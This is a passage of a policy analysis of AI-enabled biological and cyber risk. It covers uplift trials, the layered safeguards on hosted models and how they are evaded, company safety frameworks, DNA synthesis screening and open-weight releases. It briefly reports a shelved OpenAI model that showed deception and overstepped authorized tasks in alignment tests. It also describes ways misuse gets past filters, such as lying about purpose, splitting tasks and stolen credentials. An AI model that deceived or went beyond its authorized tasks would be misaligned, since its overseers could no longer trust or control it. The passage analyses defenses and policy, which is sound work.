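SecureBio argues that officials will find it harder to recognize a dangerous model in biology than in cybersecurity. A biological attack also takes physical work, so the danger grows gradually as models help with more of the process. A dangerous model could arrive before officials expect it and before they have decided what should count as dangerous.

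SecureBio therefore wants independent evaluators to have real access to frontier models, and common tests so that scores are comparable across models. It would also keep advanced biological abilities from users with unverified identities. SecureBio develops such tests, so it could benefit from these proposals. But its description of the problem fits the Active Site results, in which people using AI got further at most stages but did not complete more of the full set of tasks.

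A gradual risk is harder to handle through prior approval than through compulsory testing, because an official who can refuse a release has to decide how much help is too much, while a tester only has to report how much help the model gives. A veto could still be useful, just as speed limits are useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at a particular speed. But lawmakers would have to choose a limit and defend it, and the evidence doesn't suggest an obvious one.

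### Materials, practice and motive

Skeptics reply that these studies measure help with parts of the problem that AI was always likely to make easier. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed an entire project. The skeptics think governments would do better to control materials than to hold back models, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA.

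*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio paper by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), disputes the claim that the need for hands-on practice is a barrier to misuse. It distinguishes basic laboratory skills from expert judgment, such as working out why an experiment has failed when no manual covers the problem. Judgment takes years to develop, but people can learn the basic skills within weeks, and the paper argues that the simplest kind of misuse requires only those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in an international competition to engineer living things.

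The Active Site trial gives this argument some support. Five people in the internet-only group, which had no teacher, finished all three core tasks in eight weeks. More than half of the group managed the cell-growing task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Lack of practice is therefore a weaker barrier than many people assume, at least when someone else provides the laboratory.

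But the large number of trained biologists strengthens the skeptics' point about motive. If so many people already have the basic skills and biological attacks remain very rare, something other than a lack of skill must be holding them back. Most people have no wish to commit mass murder, and those who do may lack materials or fear being caught. Giving basic skills to millions more ordinary people would then add little danger. The danger depends on whether AI helps the few people who want to do harm and lack only the skill, and a trial with student volunteers can't show how many of them there are.

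The trials also do not cover the people AI might help most. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment, and someone who already works in a laboratory may be able to get past its controls. METR would like researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but says these will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Until such trials are done, the small effect in the 2025 trial is a poor guide to how much AI could help a trained person who intends harm.

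### Agreeing in advance what a result would mean

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by repeating the Active Site trial with current models, if both sides first predicted the results. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such predictions for the original trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many participants would finish all three core tasks.

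| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All these median forecasts were too high, and the virologists' were the furthest off. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on expert opinion alone, although 17 virologists are a small sample.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely a very large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. They defined this as an outbreak, including one from a laboratory accident, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent before the results and 0.2 percent afterwards. If a later trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median would rise to 0.7 percent.

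These probabilities are small, but if an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the increase from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would add $4 billion to the expected loss in that year alone. Delaying one model's release could easily cost less than that, though it would remove only part of the risk, since other models and accidents would remain.

The forecasters did not expect such a large effect soon. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. The work by SecureBio and RAND suggests that the rise could be faster, so a repeat would be informative. A trial of the same size would very probably detect an increase in completions from 5 to 25 percent, but researchers would need more than 2,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 7 percent from 5 percent. Anyone planning a repeat should therefore also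 agree beforehand on how to interpret partial progress.

A government could turn such predictions into an if-then rule. For example, if 25% of novices succeed with AI and only 5% without it, developers must limit a model's biological abilities to vetted users. A light-touch law would then become stricter in response to evidence, without waiting for an attack. METR adds that developers should build and test the safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

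According to METR, the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of skilled people to organize them, rather than cost. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for the largest AI companies, but it took a team of four more than a year. Such trials are also too slow for most release decisions. The eight weeks of laboratory work alone would exceed the 30-day review in President Trump's order, so officials reviewing a model before release would have to rely mostly on question tests. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether those tests are still a good guide.

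That schedule suits hosted models, because a developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem a few months after release. METR says its proposal does not work for irreversible releases, so it cannot be used for open-weight models.

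## Filters, monitoring and identity checks on hosted models

The novices in the Active Site trial used models without their biology filters, so the trial measured how much the models could help, rather than how much help an ordinary customer would get. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model has to get past several safeguards, nearly all of which developers adopted voluntarily. The industry's premise that existing safeguards and law already cover much of the risk depends partly on how well these safeguards work.

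Anthropic's release of November 9, 2026 is a useful case because it separates the model from its safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organizations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic first split a model this way in June, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public (Anthropic, 2026).

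### How the layers work

The innermost layer is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This is inexpensive, but it relies on the model to detect dishonest requests. A person who lies about their purpose can sometimes get the model to comply, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did.

Developers therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. On Fable, these classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A developer can also retrain a classifier quickly without changing the main model. Anthropic did so within about two weeks in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a failure.

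A classifier has to draw a line between requests to allow and requests to block, even though many are ambiguous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the line so that some requests that are probably harmless are also blocked, and calls this extra blocked area a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised attempts at misuse but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than that of any earlier model.

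When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead. Requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8 and those about biology go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch. A student whose innocent question is blocked can therefore get a decent answer instead of a refusal. When the filter works, rerouting also limits the user to what the weaker model can do. In June, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, which was already on sale.

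Sending blocked requests to a fallback model works only while that model is much weaker, and the gap between Anthropic's restricted and ordinary models is closing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 67.6 percent on the hacking test CyScenarioBench when it ran without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organizations could use, scored 61.7 percent. Sending blocked requests to the newest Opus model without filters would have defeated the purpose of blocking them. Developers will increasingly need strong filters on their mid-range models too.

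In account monitoring, the developer looks back over many conversations for patterns that aren't visible in any single request, and closes the accounts of people who are misusing the model. Monitoring can catch an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking parts, but often only after the model has answered, which may be too late for a biological threat.

### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

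The outermost layer, vetted access, loosens the filters for people with good reason to use the blocked abilities. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Both programs cover Opus and Sonnet models with adjusted safeguards as well as Mythos, so approval doesn't always include access to Mythos.

OpenAI's program for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. It accepts security teams and also individuals who verify their identity, so freelance researchers and volunteer software maintainers can join more easily. OpenAI also trains separate versions of its models that refuse fewer security requests, while Anthropic mostly varies the safeguards around one model. In Anthropic's table, the latest of OpenAI's versions, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61 percent on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent.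 However, each company's score comes from different tasks, so the table doesn't show which group of defenders has the better tool.

Giving more people vetted access helps more defenders but makes each check harder to do well. Even a careful check establishes only who holds the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. An approved organization may also employ someone who intends harm. Vetted access therefore works best with monitoring and is a poor replacement for it.

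### Who decides that a model is dangerous

The large developers have written safety frameworks that tie these measures to a model's abilities. Each framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. If tests show that a model has crossed one, the company must have certain safeguards in place before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones.

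Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 decision was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Mythos 5.2 came closer still to CB-2. In one exercise, expert teams worked on research problems with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model remained below CB-2.

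Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but objected to how Anthropic reached it. He wrote that the company gathers a lot of data and then "we vibe", and he wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The complaint is fair, because a rise from 8.4 to 15 days could be a small step or a serious warning, and a company that hasn't committed to a figure can always choose the interpretation that lets it release the product. Mowshowitz also thinks that most of these decisions turn out well, so the problem is how little an outsider could do about a bad decision, more than Anthropic's record.

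A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Such an update may make a threshold stricter or clearer.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can hold back a model without a government order. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for an October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

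OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, so its standards evidently affected its decision. The case is weaker evidence about misuse, because the failed tests concerned what the model did on its own, not what a criminal could do with it. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a model for many months while rivals sold something similar. Outsiders also can't count how often a company found a comparable problem and released the model anyway.

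### What the published figures measure

Anthropic has published more figures about its safeguards than most developers have. The table gives the main ones. Two are secondhand, from *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the consultancy Forrester, and *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Fable 5.1.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
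| June | Sessions in which Fable 5 handed a request to a weaker model | Under 5% | Forrester |
| June 30 | Attempts blocked that used the one technique Amazon had reported | Over 99% | Anthropic |
| August 7 | Fall in biology requests handed to a weaker model | About 85% | Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) |
| September 1 | Loss of score on Terminal-Bench, a general test of computer tasks | 5.1 points | paddo |
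| November 9 | Loss of score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks | 0.7 points | Anthropic |

A lawmaker would most want to know what share of all dangerous attempts the safeguards stop, and none of these figures measures that. The 99 percent applies to a technique that Anthropic had already studied and trained its classifier to recognize, and the rate for unfamiliar techniques is probably lower. Outside testers still find failures, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to them. According to its own documentation, Anthropic had found no critical failure in Fable 5.1 by September. The company also reports that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is encouraging, but it doesn't provide a rate that could be compared with another company's.

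The 85 percent reduction measures how much more convenient the filter became but doesn't show how accurate it is, since switching the filter off would have cut the number by 100 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use questions but didn't say how often it did.

The two drops in score show that the safeguards make models less useful even to people with no interest in hacking or biology. In September, according to paddo, cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. November's drop was only 0.7 points, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't prove that the filters had become more precise.

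Officials have also lacked a common scale for rating how serious a failure is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting one that would score a failure by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it affects, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, a regulator could require companies to report the worst failures without collecting thousands of trivial ones.

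### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when few people are trying to do harm. Take an invented example in which a company handles 100 million conversations, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones:

- Dangerous conversations missed: 100 × 0.05 = 5
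- Harmless conversations flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
- Share of flagged conversations that are dangerous: 95 ÷ 100,095 ≈ 0.1 percent

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If an employee needed five minutes to check each flag, the whole set would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four people. The company could not reasonably close every flagged account or report every flagged user to the police. Handing the request to a weaker model is more proportionate, because a wrong flag then does little harm to the user.

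Suppose the company then widens the safety margin, so that the classifier catches 99 percent of the dangerous conversations but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It now misses one dangerous conversation instead of five, but raises about 900,000 more false alarms. That is probably a bad tradeoff for routine hacking advice, which an attacker could get from an open-weight model anyway, but it may be a good one if a missed conversation could contribute to a pandemic. So a company could sensibly filter biology more strictly than hacking, and a law that set one accuracy standard for both would be a mistake.

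The example also shows why closing accounts matters. If each request has a 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who needs three dangerous answers and loses their account at the first failure has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting all three. Without bans, they could keep asking and would need about 60 requests on average. This calculation is too optimistic, because a disguise that works once will often work again. It also assumes that the person can't open another account, and the main argument for identity checks is that they make this harder to do.

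### The cost to legitimate researchers

These safeguards have restricted biologists the most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of blocked questions as "sometimes comically" broad. The company openly chose this over delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months to refine the filter, because it judged that a mistake in biology could be catastrophic.

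The August update restored access for most everyday health and teaching questions but not for professional research. Much of that research is dual-use. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came out of work on snake venom. On August 27, eleven weeks after the launch, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up an access program with the US government. On its current help page, Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology or drug development.

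This delay weakens the industry's objection to government reviews, because Anthropic's own filter kept its best model from biologists for far longer than the 30 days in President Trump's order. The filter affected only one field, whereas blocking a release would affect every user. Still, any comparison with a license should count the access that users lose to voluntary safeguards.

Security workers face similar trouble. Anthropic says Fable can help them with routine tasks, but that they should expect it to hand over many of their requests. They can apply for verification, which favors organizations that have the time and paperwork. Forrester warned in June that needing approval and a large budget had widened the gap between well-equipped defenders and the rest. Price is now less of an obstacle because Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, but defenders still need approval.

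False alarms can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before answering, including those its biology classifier stops, to discourage organized attempts to defeat the safeguards. It says it charges only for the categories with the fewest false alarms, but a biologist may still have to pay for a harmless question that is blocked because it falls within the safety margin.

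### Privacy and identity checks

A company can't look for patterns in conversations it has deleted. By default, Anthropic keeps what people write to Fable and Mythos for 30 days so it can monitor for misuse. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want a supplier to keep nothing, because the conversations may include medical records or legal advice.

Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data on computers that the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. The company announced it on September 1, 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers. The design should help against someone who has stolen a customer's password. It should help less if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would then control the records.

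The system wasn't ready when Fable 5.2 came out in November. Until it is, eligible customers can keep using the model with no data retained, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same exception covers some vetted security teams on Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters. These customers are probably among the most trustworthy, but Anthropic has in effect agreed to temporarily give up part of one safeguard because important customers wanted privacy.

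Identity checks create a record of who asked for access to advanced biology or hacking tools, which would be valuable to a foreign spy agency or a blackmailer. They may also shut out people without standard documents or an employer to vouch for them, and journalists and dissidents may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Checking only those who want the riskier abilities limits these problems, because most users never need those abilities.

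Companies also know less about their users than a strict rule might require. When the government ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals off its newest models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A law that depends on users' identities would need to give companies time to build the checks and specify what they do with users' identity documents afterward.

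### How easily a company can weaken its safeguards

Anthropic tightened its cyber filter in June 2026 and loosened its biology filter in August. Both changes seem reasonable, and a regulator would struggle to match that useful speed. But a company under pressure from a rival, or from customers annoyed by false alarms, could loosen a filter just as quickly for worse reasons. Users would notice fewer refusals and probably welcome the change. Forrester points out that even business customers depend on these safeguards without operating them.

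Company frameworks offer limited protection against this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but companies can still rewrite them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. The clause is understandable, because one company's caution achieves little if attackers can switch to a competitor's model, but it also means that the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others.

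Congress could deal with this without giving anyone a veto over releases by requiring developers of hosted models to keep classifiers and monitoring in place, report their error rates to CAISI, and give notice before weakening a safeguard. Anthropic has asked for something close to this, writing in June that the rules on testing and safeguards should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. That request weakens the premise that voluntary safeguards are enough, because Anthropic has published a good deal about how its own safeguards work.

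## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist can send a company a DNA sequence and get the matching molecule in the mail. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule, and therefore as a natural place for a safeguard. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the customer whether the advice behind the order came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. An AI developer's filters and account bans, by contrast, stop working once someone downloads an open-weight model or switches to a less careful developer.

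### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers that screen orders check both the customer and the sequence. Staff confirm that the customer is who they claim to be and has a plausible use for the product. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The same checks apply to RNA, a related molecule, which is why laws use the broader term "nucleic acids".

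Most orders raise no concern, and the supplier fills them. When the software flags one, a specialist works out whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. The supplier may then ask how the customer plans to use the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason for ordering it, so a flag leads to questions more often than to a refusal. If doubts remain, the supplier can decline the order and alert the authorities. It can also keep sales records so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the checks.

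False alarms are a problem here, as they are for the classifiers on AI models. But making and shipping DNA takes days, so a supplier has time to ask questions, whereas a chatbot's users expect an answer within seconds.

### From voluntary checks to the November 2026 policy

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to private organizations. After researchers chemically synthesized a virus in 2002, these organizations developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use. Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common safeguards, and the federal government issued guidance in 2010.

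In April 2024, the government first made screening a condition of funding. Under a White House framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened orders. President Trump directed agencies to revise or replace that framework in his executive order of May 5, 2025 on biological research. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. In the meantime, the official page on the old rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice to wait for an update.

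NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from screened suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Proof that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | Certification, with tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
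| Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from the screening service |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against their whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

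The change from self-reporting to testing matters most. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers under the 2024 framework could choose any commercial, open-source or in-house software, so two companies could both truthfully say they screened orders yet differ widely in what they caught. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, says that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. OpenAI's plan for compulsory model tests has the same weakness because it relies on CAISI, which is part of NIST.

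### Whether any law requires screening

The November policy applies only to those who take federal research money. A private company or an individual can still legally buy from a supplier that checks nothing, and a later president can rewrite the policy without Congress. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center therefore call DNA screening "a major access-control gap".

By mid-2026, no country appears to have had a law in force that required every supplier to screen orders. The UK published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. China's 2021 biosecurity law requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, but does not expressly require screening of every DNA order. New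 Zealand is also working on rules, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026).

In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would support the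 technical standards behind screening.

In mid-November, NTI was urging the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to merge the bills and aim for passage early in the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce the merged bill in the next one. Even a proposal with very little organized opposition can evidently take more than a year, which is a reason to doubt that Congress would tighten light rules as soon as the evidence changes.

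### The AI companies' letter of June 2026

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, and the Institute for Progress organized an open letter asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis. They released it late on June 3, 2026, the same day Altman was on Capitol Hill arguing against government approval of AI models. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the letter's text and signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed, as did Meta's chief AI officer. NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories at publication, and more have joined since.

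The signatories disagree on many other issues. They include Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for skepticism about dramatic claims for AI. Both could sign the letter because doing so requires little agreement about AI. The letter describes the evidence on present dangers as "genuinely mixed", which is a fair reading of the uplift trials, and notes that biologists and governments worried about DNA orders long before chatbots existed.

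The letter also encourages states to consider setting their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Several of the same companies want Congress to override state laws on frontier models. These positions are compatible if the states all adopt the same standard, but the companies clearly accept state rules more readily when the rules apply to another industry.

This could lead people to suspect that AI companies are shifting the burden of a danger they helped create onto DNA suppliers. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the signatories' own technology has made the threat worse. The AI companies would pay almost nothing under a screening law, while DNA suppliers would have to buy software, question customers and undergo audits.

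However, the suppliers themselves are asking for the law. Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and Senator Tom Cotton's office lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of S. 3741. Companies that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. It could also favor big suppliers over small ones, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, among the risks.

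Not every AI company offered screening as a substitute for rules on itself. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that asked for mandatory DNA screening, independent evaluation of its own models, and some way to block or deter dangerous releases. The charge of burden-shifting is stronger against a company that supports screening but opposes any comparable duty for AI developers. That would be a reason to criticize the company, but screening would still be worth having.

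### How many suppliers screen, and how well

The published figures on screening are patchy. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening, has long estimated that they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But capacity is the wrong measure of protection, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and a single small company could be enough.

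*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, an organization that works to prevent biological catastrophes. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers of DNA and DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to companies that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would both screen and pass the tests, so more than a quarter would still be unreliable after the goals had been met.

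The best-known audit gave a much worse result. In 2023, MIT researchers placed test orders with 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped the material. The test came before the 2024 framework and the sales were legal, so it is a poor guide to what suppliers would do now under a binding rule. It is still strong evidence that having a screening policy does not guarantee that a supplier will stop a worrying order. In 2025, researchers found gaps in screening software, and its makers distributed fixes. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current screening as uneven across the industry and predicts that checks based on fixed lists will become less effective over time, so suppliers will need regular updates.

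NIST's planned tests should produce better evidence, but naming the companies that failed would undermine "strategic ambiguity", one of the goals Monrad and colleagues set. They mean that a malicious buyer shouldn't be able to work out which supplier is likely to let an order through. NIST could publish totals and give individual results only to the companies and to Congress. Outsiders would then know whether screening was improving without learning which companies were worst at it.

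### Why opponents of model approval accept this mandate

As written, the November policy is stricter than anything OpenAI has proposed for AI. Suppliers need certification before they can sell to federally funded researchers, they must use screening tools that a government body has verified, and synthesis machines must block jobs that a screener has not cleared. Anyone who objects on principle to the government deciding in advance who may sell a product should object to this policy too, but few do, mostly for practical reasons.

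A DNA supplier has the narrow duty of deciding whether one sequence matches a list and whether one customer has a good reason to want it. An official reviewing an AI model has to judge what millions of people might do with a product that can discuss almost anything, and the biology trials suggest no obvious point at which its help becomes too much. A wrong decision about a model also affects all its users, not just the one experiment that a mistake about a DNA order would delay.

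Screening is also cheap by comparison, and the letter calls it one of the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available". Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who supports the new policy, still expects it to create a great deal of work for the biosafety staff of research institutions, 王 reports. But many large suppliers already pay for screening, which is good evidence that they can do it and stay in business. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that screening serves both economic and security interests.

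The most important difference may be that DNA is a physical product. Unlike a copy of an open-weight model, it has to come from a supplier or a machine, and relatively few companies can make it well. Regulators therefore have a manageable number of businesses to inspect, and they can locate and fine these businesses, which also have customers they want to keep.

### Machines, foreign suppliers and other ways round the bottleneck

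Benchtop synthesizers are weakening order screening because they let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a company that could check the request. The new policy addresses this by building screening into the machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it covers only new ones, according to 王. Many older machines are already in laboratories and can last for years. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Congress could pay for a buyback, which would probably get more of the old machines out of use than encouragement alone.

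Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. The United States can restrict which suppliers American researchers buy from, but it can't make a company abroad check an order from a customer in a third country. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could persuade foreign suppliers to screen anyway. That incentive is considerable, since a market estimate cited in AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts North America's share of the DNA synthesis market at about 55 percent, but it has little influence on a company that sells only elsewhere. Congress has acted on foreign suppliers in one small area. A December 2025 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Ensuring intelligence community procurement of domestic United States production of synthetic DNA*, restricts American intelligence agencies' dealings with certain Chinese suppliers. It protects the agencies' own supply chain but doesn't affect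 what those suppliers sell to others.

Gronvall emphasizes that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Someone who already works in a laboratory may not need to order anything suspicious. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Christine Wormuth, who runs NTI and signed the June letter, likewise describes screening as part of a layered defense that should include controlled access to risky tools. In biology, screening therefore gives some support to the industry's premise that existing safeguards cover much of the risk, but it would give more if the law covered every buyer and every machine.

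Screening DNA orders does nothing to prevent cyberattacks, because a hacker doesn't need to order a physical product that a supplier could refuse to ship. The nearest equivalent is probably requiring likely targets to fix known weaknesses quickly. Anthropic's June framework proposes binding schedules for these fixes at critical infrastructure operators, adjusted to what each sector can manage. As with DNA screening, someone other than the AI developer would bear the cost. But the schedules would apply to thousands of utilities and hospitals, which have not asked for them as the DNA suppliers have asked for screening.

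## Kimi K3.1 Pro and models anyone can download

DNA screening and repair deadlines work no matter which model an attacker uses, but a company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up its filters, monitoring and account bans. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models at writing software. Moonshot tried to make the release safer by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

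### What a developer gives up

A published model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study which found that well-meaning users sometimes accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it to a new purpose. License terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce against someone running a private copy.

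When the developer of a hosted model fixes a filter, every user gets the new version. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better model and hope people switch to it, because anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

Many legitimate users want a model that its developer can't control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no company or government can switch the model off. A downloaded model would have kept working in June, when Anthropic cut off everyone's access to its newest models.

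### What removing the hacking material achieved

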